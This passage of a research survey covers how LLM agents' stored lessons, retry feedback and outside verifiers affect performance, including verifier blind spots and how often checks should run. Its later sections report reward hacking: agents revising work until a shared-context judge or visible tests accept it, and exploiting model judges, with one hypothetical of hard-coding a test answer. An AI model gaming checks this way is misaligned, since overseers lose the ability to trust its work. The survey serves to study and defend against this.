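| ExpeL's rules and trajectories | 45.0% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Reflexion's notes | 52.9% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after each task | 59.9% |

The agent that discarded guidance had the best average and made fewer model calls, about 9.3 per task compared with 10.2 for the agent that stored lessons. Adding lessons to stored trajectories lowered the average by about four points.

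The same figures are also good evidence that lessons are useful, since both the agent with stored lessons and the Reflexion agent did better than the agent without memory in all nine combinations. The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that agents would do better with no memory. But lessons can also make an agent perform worse. With Llama-4-Scout, ExpeL succeeded on 7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 29% for the same model with no memory.

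The agent that discards its guidance also chooses how to use its records, so the averages don't isolate the effect of storing lessons. A narrower comparison varied only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
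| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding helped every time, but much more with Llama, the weaker model. A stronger model may write fewer bad lessons or be better at disregarding them. Wang and colleagues didn't run the comparison on frontier models.

### Do errors reproduce?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the harm comes partly from "error reproduction", in which a false lesson shapes an agent's actions, and the record of those actions leads the agent to write the same lesson again. This happened with the upload page. Deleting the lesson can't stop the process if the record still includes actions the lesson shaped.

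The researchers traced each new lesson's ancestors, the stored lessons that had been in the context when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

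This doesn't establish that the error passed from one lesson to the next. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both the old lesson and the new one look harmful even if they were true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report how many lessons were in each group. A direct test would be to plant a known false lesson, delete it after a few tasks and check whether the agent writes it again.

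Removing only the bad lessons might work as well as discarding all of them. One agent, AutoRefine, scored its lessons by how often they accompanied success. Every two rounds, it deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons it had used at least three times. It averaged 46.7%, slightly below the agent that stored lessons without pruning them, though the two agents also wrote and retrieved lessons differently.

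Screening by another model worked better. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each lesson before the agent stored it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the agent that normally discards its guidance was given the screened lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even lessons that pass a review can apparently hurt performance, perhaps because a rule that was right for one task doesn't fit the next.

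### Evidence that agents ignore their lessons

A false lesson can only do harm if it affects what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents often make little use of the content of their lessons. They tested four memory systems, including ReasoningBank and ExpeL (built by a different group), with 13 models. Before the agent read its memory, they replaced the lessons with damaged text, irrelevant remarks or rows of symbols, and separately scrambled or replaced the stored trajectories.

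On most tasks, changing the trajectories lowered success considerably, while changing the lessons made little difference. The clearest case was ReasoningBank, which keeps only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols did almost no harm. The result held for larger models too.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. Models also give more weight to the current task than to text from memory, according to an analysis of which parts of the input influenced the output. On some questions, a model knows enough to answer without help. With ExpeL and Qwen3-32B, for instance, replacing either the lessons or the trajectories changed the score by at most five points on two sets of 100 questions.

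The experiment does not show that agents would ignore false lessons, because it replaced their lessons with text that no competent reader would follow. The damaged versions contained visible error labels in the middle of sentences, and one of the irrelevant remarks was that art expresses human creativity. A model that disregards such text might still follow a false instruction that is clear and plausible.

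Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of instructions for the simulated apps of AppWorld, with each pair giving a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same purpose. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks with no instructions, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The model clearly used the content, since the two versions had different effects. It completed only about one task fewer with the incorrect instructions than with none, so it may have noticed that they didn't work. The choice of tool in Nakayashiki's experiment also depended on what the note contained.

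Zhao and colleagues also found cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted these failures into three groups: the lesson distracted the agent from its goal, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the web page, or it assumed it had succeeded and stopped checking. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the type of website. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because two runs of the same agent can differ. Still, they suggest that lessons can harm performance in individual cases even when they barely change the average.

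The results are compatible if agents skim over vague advice but act on specific instructions. "Check your work carefully" may have no effect, while "the upload page is broken, paste the text instead" gives the agent a specific action to take. If so, specific lessons help more than vague ones when they are true, but also do more harm when they are false. Researchers could test this by replacing specific, correct lessons with equally specific false ones, and doing the same with vague lessons.

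Storing only trajectories doesn't remove the danger, because agents rely on them more heavily than on lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, a 2025 study by Xiong et al. that Nakayashiki and Choi et al. both cite, found that agents follow retrieved experiences closely, so errors in old records spread to new tasks. A trajectory does have one advantage over a lesson because it normally includes what the environment returned. In the upload example, the note records only that the page is broken, but the trajectory also shows which button the agent clicked, so a later review could still find the real mistake.

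## What feedback must tell the agent

When an agent's work fails, the feedback it gets can range from a single word to a full explanation that includes the right answer. Fuller feedback sometimes helps more, but in several experiments most of the gain came from telling the agent only whether its work was correct, which determines whether it should try again or stop.

### One failing program

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and it writes this:

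```
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle item. That works for [1, 3, 5], whose median is 3. But a list with an even number of items has two middle items, and its median is their average. For [1, 3, 5, 7], the function returns 5 instead of 4.

| Feedback | Example | What the agent still has to do |
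|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong" | Find the fault, explain it and correct it |
| Place | "The fault is in the last line" | Explain the fault and correct it |
| Reason | "An even-length list has two middle items" | Write the correction |
| Correct value | "[1, 3, 5, 7] should give 4, not 5" | Work out a rule that gives 4 |

If the agent learns only that its program is wrong, it can at least discard the program and write another. If it learns only where the error is, it might shift the position by one and return 3, which is also wrong. If it learns why the program is wrong, the correction is nearly determined. If it learns the correct value, it can test its next version, but it could also cheat by adding a line that returns 4 for this list alone.

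How much information the agent needs from feedback depends on what the model has already learned. A model that can write this function has probably learned what a median is, so a second attempt may well succeed without any explanation. If the program instead contained a wrong melting point, and the model had never learned the correct value, the feedback would need to include it.

### Verdicts and critiques in planning

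Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 with sound verifiers, programs that accepted every correct solution and no incorrect ones. After a failed attempt, GPT-4 received just the word "wrong", the first error, or a list of all errors. As a control, they resent the original prompt, with no history of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. Each score in the table comes from 100 problems.

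| Task | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

On every task except ordinary Blocksworld, the details in the feedback made almost no difference. GPT-4 did better on those tasks with up to 25 fresh attempts than with any form of feedback. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

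Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters less than earlier work claimed, but ordinary Blocksworld is a large exception. Pointing out the first faulty action there raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%.

The disguised version, which replaces the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words, offers a possible explanation. Its verifier might report that "succumb object a" failed because it requires "pain object". This report is as precise as before. GPT-4 did no better with it, though the scores were too low to reveal a small benefit. The contrast suggests that details help only when the model can work out how to use them.

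### Why feedback needs a placebo

A retry with feedback also gives the model another chance, adds its failed work to the context, and lengthens the prompt. To find out whether the information in the feedback matters, researchers need a placebo, a message that resembles feedback but contains no information about the fault.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran such a test on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight programming model. The benchmark was MBPP+, which has 378 problems from MBPP with extra tests. When a program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

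| What the model received on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task alone | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was incorrect | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

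The test output gave the failing input, the expected result and the actual result, like the correct-value message about the median. It seems to have helped the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retry. Compared with the placebo notice, however, it made no difference to that model and no significant difference to the others.

Retrying with a failed program in the context lowered the smallest model's score by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Between 33% and 68% of these retries produced a program nearly identical to the failed one, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The penalty mostly disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose failed programs were presumably closer to correct.

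The tests were still useful. In every condition, the pass/fail result determined whether the model should try again, and there would have been no gain without it. The small models just didn't benefit measurably from any further detail.

Feedback can make the correct action more likely and still make a model do worse. *Feedback That Backfires* measured how a record of a failed call changed the probability of the next action in four models with at most 0.6 billion parameters. In three of them, the record made the correct call more likely, but it raised the probability of the failed call even more.

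The evidence from other small models is mixed. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found signs that facts from running the program helped more than generic feedback, but not more than a fresh attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied agents that write programs to control robots and found that feedback for the right type of failure did no better than feedback for a different type. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to +4.8, so a modest benefit remains possible.

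*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the content of feedback had a much larger effect on agents. Its method diagnoses a suspect step in a finished run, replays the run with a correction based on that diagnosis, and checks whether the outcome changes. Pakhomov and colleagues report that the agents in that study corrected their errors in 78.7% of cases with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo and 35.6% with no hint.

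The placebo therefore accounts for about 11 of the 43 points gained, and the correct content for the other 32. The content may have mattered more here because these hints stated the diagnosis, whereas Verma's small models had to work it out from the test output. The models and tasks also differed.

A placebo message can affect an agent's performance. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments on AppWorld, a neutral note changed one model's results. If an experiment compares a hint only with no message, the measured effect may come from receiving any message at all rather than from what the hint says.

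### The place without the reason

Programmers can sometimes infer where a fault is from the tests. If failing tests run a line and passing tests mostly skip it, the line is suspect. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used a standard score for this:

s = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p)),

where N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. This score cannot find the fault in the median function. Every test runs every line, so all the lines get the same score.

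Jha collected 488 incorrect programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. With only the tests an agent would have in practice, the method could find a usable place in 9.0% of the programs. In 212 cases, the program passed all of those tests and failed only hidden ones, so an agent would not have known anything was wrong.

A larger set of tests made it possible to locate a suspect passage in 177 programs. The model then rewrote that passage, rewrote an equally long passage elsewhere, or wrote a new program. About 4% of attempts succeeded when the model rewrote the suspect passage, 1% when it rewrote the other passage, and 10% when it wrote a new program. The advantage of rewriting the suspect passage over the other passage was not statistically significant in any single model, but writing a new program was clearly better overall.

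These results show the drawback of confining a model to a small edit. In almost half of the attempts to fill a gap, the model wrote back exactly the text that Jha had removed. An agent that is told where the error is and can change anything might do better, as PaLM 2 did when Tyen and colleagues told it which step was wrong and let it continue from there. Jha also cites an experiment by Luan and colleagues on multi-agent systems, in which corrections aimed at the symptoms repaired 20% of failures, compared with 7% for an unguided rerun.

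Knowing where an error is may even mislead an agent that has the wrong explanation for it. *BenchTrace* (2026) had agents review a failure and then tested whether they could avoid it. Agents that detected, located and correctly diagnosed the failure avoided it significantly more often than the rest, but correct location by itself was associated with avoiding it less often. This is a correlation, but the median function shows how it could happen. An agent that blames the last line for the wrong reason may replace one wrong position with another.

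### What an explanation adds

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared telling a model only that its answer was wrong with giving it a detailed explanation. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanations using the answer key and, where available, the full solution, and a filter hid the final answer. Three Llama models had up to ten attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, their final scores were 27 to 33 points higher with explanations than with the verdict alone.

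That is a large benefit, though the comparison probably overstates it. The Llama models always chose the most probable next word, which makes it harder for them to abandon a failed approach when told only that their answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues separately tried more varied sampling, which improved results. An explanation based on a full solution can also reveal most of that solution, even with the last number hidden.

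Users can supply such explanations in ordinary conversation. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert faults into answers to difficult requests. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database lost its condition, so it would have deleted every user. Other models then revised the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the faults with the comment and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

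In some cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault only when it revised with the comment. When a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions in those cases, it preferred the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. An experiment that relies on another model's preferences can therefore miss a real benefit of feedback.

### When only the correct value will do

Chemistry provides a clear case of errors that a model cannot always repair by thinking again. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a program that extracts claims from a model's answer and checks them against databases and physical laws. If a claim fails, the model receives the reference value and answers again. They express the remaining share of wrong answers as

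error afterwards = e × (1 − d × p) + (1 − e) × f × b,

where e is the initial share of wrong answers, d is the share of wrong answers that the program detects, and p is the share of detected errors that the model repairs. The last two terms concern right answers: f is the share that the program flags by mistake, and b is the share of those that the model then spoils. So d × p is the recovery rate, and f × b is the harm rate.

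For molecular formulas, e was 22%, d was 82% and p was 97%. If we ignore false alarms, the equation predicts that 4.5% of answers would still be wrong, close to the observed 4%. Weaker models benefited most. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5 started at 1% and could improve little.

Formation energies, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements, were harder to check. The program caught only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged an answer when repeated samples from the model disagreed. This raised detection to about 94%, but the error rate didn't improve.

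The new detector supplied no reference value, so the model often replaced one wrong number with another. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct formation energies. The missing reference values and the false alarms both contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Trying again can still work if the model sometimes produces the right value. For formation energies, choosing the best of eight answers left an error rate of 21%, slightly lower than the rate after correction with the database. For a rare molecular formula that the model had never learned, all eight answers could be wrong.

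A reference value can be the wrong standard. One checker compared band gaps (the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material) with a database of calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones. It reported 116 errors, but 107 of these were correct measured values. A unit test with the wrong expected result would cause the same problem, because the agent would have to break a working program to pass it.

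The check must also cover the final answer. In 52 further tasks, the model had to use a chemical fact, for example to calculate a molar mass from a formula. Accuracy was 80% when the program checked only the facts, and 83% without any checks. An audit of 205 flags found that 203 concerned claims irrelevant to the answer. When the program also checked the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%, mostly because of Qwen3-235B. For the median function, the equivalent mistake would be to test whether the list was sorted but not whether the result was correct.

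### Failing to find, read, accept or act

An agent may have good evidence available and still not change its answer. An agent repairing the median function might never test an even-length list. It might run that test but not open the output, or read the output and keep its old program. It might also work out the correction but never save it.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) separated these failures using BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that require combining facts from a collection of about 100,000 documents. They first collected wrong answers that each model gave without documents. They then put a model's wrong answer back into the conversation and varied the evidence the model received.

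Finding the right page was not enough for the agents to answer correctly. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the share of pages containing the answer that the agents retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6.

Even when Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the two agents they tested opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per agent, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

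To study acceptance, the researchers removed the search tools and gave the model passages containing the correct answer. They compared its accuracy on the same questions and passages with and without its earlier wrong answer. In one version the model had stated the wrong answer confidently, and in another the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

| Model | Change after its own confident answer (points) | Change when the user insisted (points) |
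|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

After its confident statement, Nemotron no longer correctly answered 102 questions that it had been able to answer from the same passages, while it correctly answered 18 that it had previously missed. Because the passages were the same, neither search nor reading can explain the 102 losses. The other three models' results barely changed, which shows that an earlier mistake doesn't have to override good evidence.

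GPT-OSS-120B failed differently when the user insisted. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the earlier claim, it declined to answer 34 and repeated the wrong answer to 19. The request to confirm the claim may have caused some of these refusals, because a model that couldn't confirm it might reply only that it couldn't.

Jiang and colleagues found that stronger models from 2025 also resisted good feedback. On AIME, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. They classified most of the persistent errors as failures to use clear and accurate feedback.

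In the last failure, Nemotron kept searching although the decisive passage had been in its context from the start. In 19 of 51 runs with search tools, it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Without search tools, it answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages.

A developer can identify which failure is responsible by rerunning a failed task with one change at a time. If the agent succeeds when given the passage, the developer should improve search or how the agent opens pages. If it succeeds only after the developer removes its earlier answer, more search results are unlikely to help. An agent that has the passage but never finishes needs a better rule for when to stop searching.

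## How independent and how frequent outside checks must be

A verifier can only help correct the errors it detects, however detailed its feedback. Suppose 10% of an agent's work is wrong and the agent repairs everything the verifier reports. If the verifier misses 10% of the agent's errors, 1% of the work stays wrong, and if it misses 40%, 4% does.

Running the verifier again would help if it missed errors at random. If each run had an independent 40% chance of missing each error, five runs would leave about 1% of the errors, and 0.1% of the work would still be wrong. But a verifier that shares the agent's mistaken belief will accept the same error every time. After the first pass it finds no more errors, and 4% of the work stays wrong however often it runs.

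Repetition can work very well when errors are mostly random. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake by asking models for each move several times and taking a vote. The wrong answers varied enough that they never outvoted the right one. But each move was simple, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may give the same wrong answer in every vote.

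### Detectable and blind errors

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a loop in which a cheap model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the cheap model then trains on the replacements. Let q be the share of the cheap model's answers that are wrong at the start, and β the share of those errors that the verifier accepts. The detectable errors are d = q(1 − β) and the blind errors are b = qβ. In each round,

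dₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)dₜ

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − γ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁),

where c is the share of detectable errors that training removes, and γ is the number of blind errors that disappear for each detectable one. The detectable errors shrink towards zero, which leaves

floor = qβ − γq(1 − β).

With q = 10% and β = 40%, the floor is 4% if the model learns nothing about its blind errors (γ = 0). If removing four detectable errors also removes one blind error, the floor is 2.5%.

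The idealised assumptions are that the verifier always misses the same kinds of error, the kinds of question do not change, c and γ stay constant, and the stronger model's own errors fade away. In a simulation, the cheap model began with 43.8% of its answers wrong, and the verifier missed 76% of those errors. If training had removed only the kinds of error the verifier could detect, the error rate could not have fallen below 33.4%. It ended at 24.9% because the training also removed many errors that the verifier missed. When the model also trained on the answers the verifier had accepted, including the wrong ones, its error rate ended at 29.6%.

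Rajput and colleagues never observed this floor with real language models, because training on the corrections made their small models worse. They did measure blind spots, using arithmetic and mathematics problems whose answers they hid from the verifier, GPT-4o-mini. It missed 12% of the errors made by a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by one with 14 billion. They attribute this to stronger models making subtler errors.

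On harder problems, GPT-4.1, the stronger verifier, missed about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4o-mini missed 42%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones.

A developer who relies on the verifier's reports will not see the blind errors. In one of the training runs, the verifier reported an error rate of about 3% in the delivered answers throughout, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. To find the true rate, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted work by other means. If 4% of it is wrong, a sample of 200 items should contain about eight errors.

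### How often different models make the same mistake

Using another company's model as the checker may not make the check fully independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

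Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest and an answer key can contain mistakes. It is more worrying that, when they erred, accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often than weak ones did, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a second model would miss. Suppose the second model answers each question itself and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the agent got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the agent's errors. An initial error rate of 10% then falls to 3%.

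Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A model's bias towards its own work can extend to work by similar models. One study scored the similarity of two models as 0 if they agreed no more than their accuracy implied and 1 if they were identical and fully confident. Nine models judged written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of that correlation reflects accuracy, because strong judges resemble strong models, but the link remained for every judge after the study controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of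 the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures may not hold for agents in late 2026.

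Adding more models to a panel helps less than one might hope. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. However, people often disagree about these items, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the truth.

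A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which. Panels can sometimes help, though. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges that labelled product data was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

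### Four kinds of check

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, containing 150 planted errors, from the earlier study of fresh sessions. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Song's automatic matching of reports to errors has also not been audited, and the 56.7% came from the best of the possible pairings of runs, which still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

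*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 37 open-weight models checked answers to nine sets of problems. Models gained most from verifiers from other model families and least from checking themselves. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving the problem.

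A program can be a far more independent check if the agent did not write it. An agent that misreads a request may write tests that repeat the misreading. Switching to a different formal language does not reliably prevent this. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25% of cases if they used the same formal language and 22% if they used different ones. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 10% to 6%.

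People also make different mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. A person who reads only the agent's summary loses much of this advantage, because the summary leaves out whatever the agent failed to notice.

None of these studies compares all four kinds of check on the same work, so the table is a rough judgement.

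| Check | Independence | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new context | Low: it keeps the same knowledge and false beliefs | Broad | One more model call |
| Another model | Moderate, and lower if the models are similar | Broad | One model call, more for a strong model |
| Program | High if someone else wrote it | Only what it tests | Low per run, but someone has to build it |
| Person | High if the person sees the work itself | Broad, but only for a sample | High |

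*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for coding agents. Tests and model judges both take few resources to run. Tests are fairly hard to fool but cover little of what a user wants. Model judges cover more, but a strong agent can learn to exploit them. Experts avoid both problems but cannot review everything.

Combining checks works best when they fail for different reasons. If a program misses 40% of errors and a person independently misses 20%, together they miss 8%, so if 10% of the work was wrong, 0.8% of it still has an undetected error. If the person misses only errors that the program also misses, the two together still miss 20%. The person catches additional errors only by also reviewing work that the program accepted.

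### How often to check

The earlier illustration of how errors multiply on a long task also shows how much review an agent needs. Let fresh errors arise at a constant rate a per step, while each standing error breeds new ones at rate g and review removes it at rate m. The expected stock of errors, E, stops changing when

a + gE = mE,

which gives E = a/(m − g). The stock can settle there only if m exceeds g.

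With a = 0.01, g = 0.02 and m = 0.05, the stock of errors settles at 0.01/0.03, or one third. With m = 0.01, it grows without limit. An agent that starts with no errors has 1.7 after 100 steps and about 144 after 500. Halving a, the rate of fresh errors, would halve these numbers but would not stop the growth.

The removal rate depends on how often the check runs and how much it catches. If a check every k steps removes a share s of the standing errors, the stock stays bounded only if

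(1 − s)(1 + g)ᵏ < 1.

With g = 0.02, a check that removes 60% of the errors must run at least every 46 steps, while one that removes 90% can run as rarely as every 116 steps.

This assumes that each check has some chance of removing any given error. If the verifier always misses the same 40%, m is zero for those errors. However often the verifier runs, they accumulate at least as fast as new ones appear, and faster if they lead to further errors. The error floor, which is fixed on a single task, therefore keeps rising over a long one, and only a check with different blind spots can stop it.

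Coding agents show something similar when they build on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and extend them in stages, without showing them the test results. In 77% of runs, the programs' complexity became more concentrated in a few already complicated functions. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. In the formula's terms, better instructions seem to have lowered the initial stock of problems without raising m above g. Complicated code can still be correct, but the share of stages in which the programs passed the core tests also fell, from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, though the later stages may simply have been harder.

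Checking after every step would keep errors from spreading, but it costs time and money. Suppose a step costs 1, a check costs V, and each step goes wrong with a small probability p. If a check fails, the agent returns to the last verified point and redoes the k steps since then. The extra cost per step is then roughly V/k for the checks and pk for the repeated work, and the total is lowest at

k = √(V/p).

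If a check takes as much work as four steps, the agent should check about every 20 steps when one step in 100 goes wrong, and about every 200 steps when one in 10,000 does.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of such a rule and tests its predictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The predictions identified the most efficient interval at every level of checking overhead tested. A program judged each stretch of work, so the test does not show how well the rule works with an unreliable verifier. The rule also assumes that the agent can undo its work. An irreversible step, such as sending a payment, needs a check beforehand, whatever the average interval.

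When a person does the checking, the best interval depends just as strongly on the agent's reliability. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a person working with an image-editing agent. In this model, the person should confirm nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer, but at 99%, one check at the end is enough. These results are for finishing a short task quickly. Over a longer task, even an agent with 99% reliability would need checks along the way.

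Without prompting, agents check much less often than this. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), seven models worked on tasks in a computer terminal. After editing a file, they ran a recognisable check before the next edit only 7% to 17% of the time. When the system sent a reminder after an edit, a check followed within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. Developers can therefore use reminders to make checks more frequent with little effort, but reminders don't help with errors that the checks miss.

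### When the agent works towards the check

A check also loses value when an agent revises its work specifically to pass that check. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises the score that stands for a goal without getting closer to the goal. It can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because when the agent keeps revising until the check accepts the work, any remaining errors are ones the check misses.

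Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this in a loop that involved no training. A model rewrote 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the same model acted as judge, scoring each version and suggesting changes. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than human graders did. In the last round the human ratings fell, but the judge's scores did not.

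A GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge in the loop and the human raters also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Sharing a context therefore seems to have mattered more than sharing a model. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. These models are long out of date, and essay quality is partly a matter of taste, but Self-Refine also uses one model to write, score and rewrite.

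Later studies looked for the same problem in coding agents, which usually get their feedback from tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether these features worked together, as the written instructions required. Agents passed almost all of the visible tests on every task but often did much worse on the hidden ones.

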